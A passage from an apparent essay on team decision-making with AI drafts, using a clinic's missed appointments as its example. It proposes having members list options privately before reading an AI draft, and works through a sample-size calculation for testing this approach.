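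The request should ask for all the options at once, because a model's ideas differ more within one list than across separate sessions. It could also require each option to address a different cause of missed appointments, so that the list isn't six kinds of reminder. This step is inferred, because no experiment described here compared teams given one full draft with teams given several short options.

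The team next puts everything on one list and removes duplicates. The AI's ideas then come in before the team screens the options, as they did for the better-rated teams in Huang's experiment. Every option should have the same length and form, for instance one sentence on what the clinic would do and one on why it might work, so that members' rough notes don't look weak beside the AI's finished text.

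It is harder to decide whether to show who proposed each option. If the list has no names, a nurse can suggest something her manager dislikes. But the seniors in Lee and colleagues' experiment dismissed ideas they thought came from a machine, and members could dismiss an unusual idea on a list without names for the same reason. One compromise is to leave names off at first and let members speak up for their own options during the discussion.

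For the screen, members could privately score each option against the agreed aims and add up the scores before they argue. The calculation by Alsobay and colleagues suggests simple counting can beat a group's overall impression, though no group in their experiment tried it.

Suppose the team keeps evening appointments, reminders and transport. If somebody then suggests telephone consultations, the team scores the idea on the same aims and swaps it for the weakest of the three if it scores higher. Since a team short of time may ignore a late idea, the chair should reserve the last ten minutes for this step or allow a short second look the next day.

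The AI system writes the memo only now, about the option the team chose. Before anyone edits the text, one member asks what assumptions it contains, as in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues.

### What changes for a design review

A review starts from a finished proposal, so the team can't postpone the draft, but reviewers can postpone reading it. Suppose the clinic has chosen reminders and an AI system has designed the software that will send them. Before opening the design, the reviewers would agree on its requirements. For example, the software might have to reach patients who have no mobile phone and never reveal a diagnosis to a relative who answers a call. Each reviewer would then list ways such a system could fail and one other way to meet the hardest requirement.

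In one session, the AI sees only the requirements and proposes other designs. In another, it looks for faults in the existing design. Reviewers should see its list of faults only after they have written their own. Tufano and colleagues recommended this order for code review but didn't test it.

A team can fix ten faults in a design, so it should keep every serious one on its list, however late somebody notices it. But it can choose only one design, and switching to another takes more effort as work proceeds. If the existing design is worth 70 points and an alternative is worth 80, switching makes sense while it takes 2 points of effort but not once it takes 15. A team that wants real alternatives should therefore hold a first review when the design is still a one-page sketch.

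### How an organisation could test itself

An organisation can check with little effort whether private lists contain options that an AI draft misses. For its next ten decisions, it could obtain a draft as usual but leave it unopened until everyone has written down their options, then count how many of the team's serious options are missing from the draft. If there are hardly any, private listing may not be worth the trouble. If there are many, the team still doesn't know whether it would have thought of them after reading the draft. To find out, it would need to compare these decisions with similar ones where it read the draft first.

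To test the procedure properly, the organisation could toss a coin for each decision, before anyone consults an AI system, to determine whether the team starts from an AI draft or follows the procedure. Somebody would list every option under consideration when the team begins to choose, and a colleague who doesn't know which method produced the list would count the distinct options.

Suppose teams that follow the procedure consider 4 distinct options on average, and the organisation wants to be able to detect a fall to 3 when they start from a draft. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the number of decisions needed in each arm, at 80% power and a 5% significance level, is

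2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / (4 − 3)² = 35.3

or about 36. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a difference of half an option would take four times as many, about 141 per arm. Twelve teams that each make one suitable decision a month would complete the 72 decisions in six months, whereas a single team would need six years.

If a coin toss assigns each decision to an arm, teams may carry habits over from one arm to the other. Assigning whole teams avoids this but requires more decisions, because decisions by the same team tend to resemble each other. If each team contributes six decisions and the correlation between them is 0.2, the required number doubles (1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2), to about 72 decisions per arm, or 12 teams.

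The count is also easy to inflate. A procedure that makes everyone write three options will produce longer lists even if most entries are padding, so a rise from 3 to 4 would by itself show only that the teams had followed instructions. The organisation should count only options that at least one member privately rates as acceptable. It could also record how often the final choice was missing from the AI's first answer. People outside the team, who don't know which trial arm it was in, could compare the final choice with the options the team rejected.

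### When the procedure is not worth its time

The procedure might take each of the clinic's six members 20 minutes longer than editing a draft, or two hours of staff time in total. If it leads to a better choice once in ten decisions, the improvement must be worth more than 20 hours of staff time to justify the procedure. A better plan for the clinic's appointments could easily be worth that much, but better wording for a waiting-room poster would not be.

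Some larger decisions don't need the procedure either. If the clinic can try reminders for a month and stop without much loss, it may learn more from a trial than from a longer meeting. In an emergency, delay can do more harm than a mediocre choice. If a team has followed up its earlier AI drafts and found that well over four in five were as good as they looked, it has reason to trust the next one on a similar subject. If the members know nothing relevant that the AI lacks, their private lists will add little, and they can ask the AI for several options and go straight to screening them. If the manager has already decided on reminders, asking for help with the memo is more honest than staging a search for alternatives.

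For decisions in between, a team could use a much shorter version. Before opening the draft, each person spends two minutes writing down what they think is causing the problem and one thing they would do about it. For six people, this takes 12 minutes of staff time in total. No experiment has tested such a short exercise on a team, but at the clinic it might be enough to get evening appointments onto the list.
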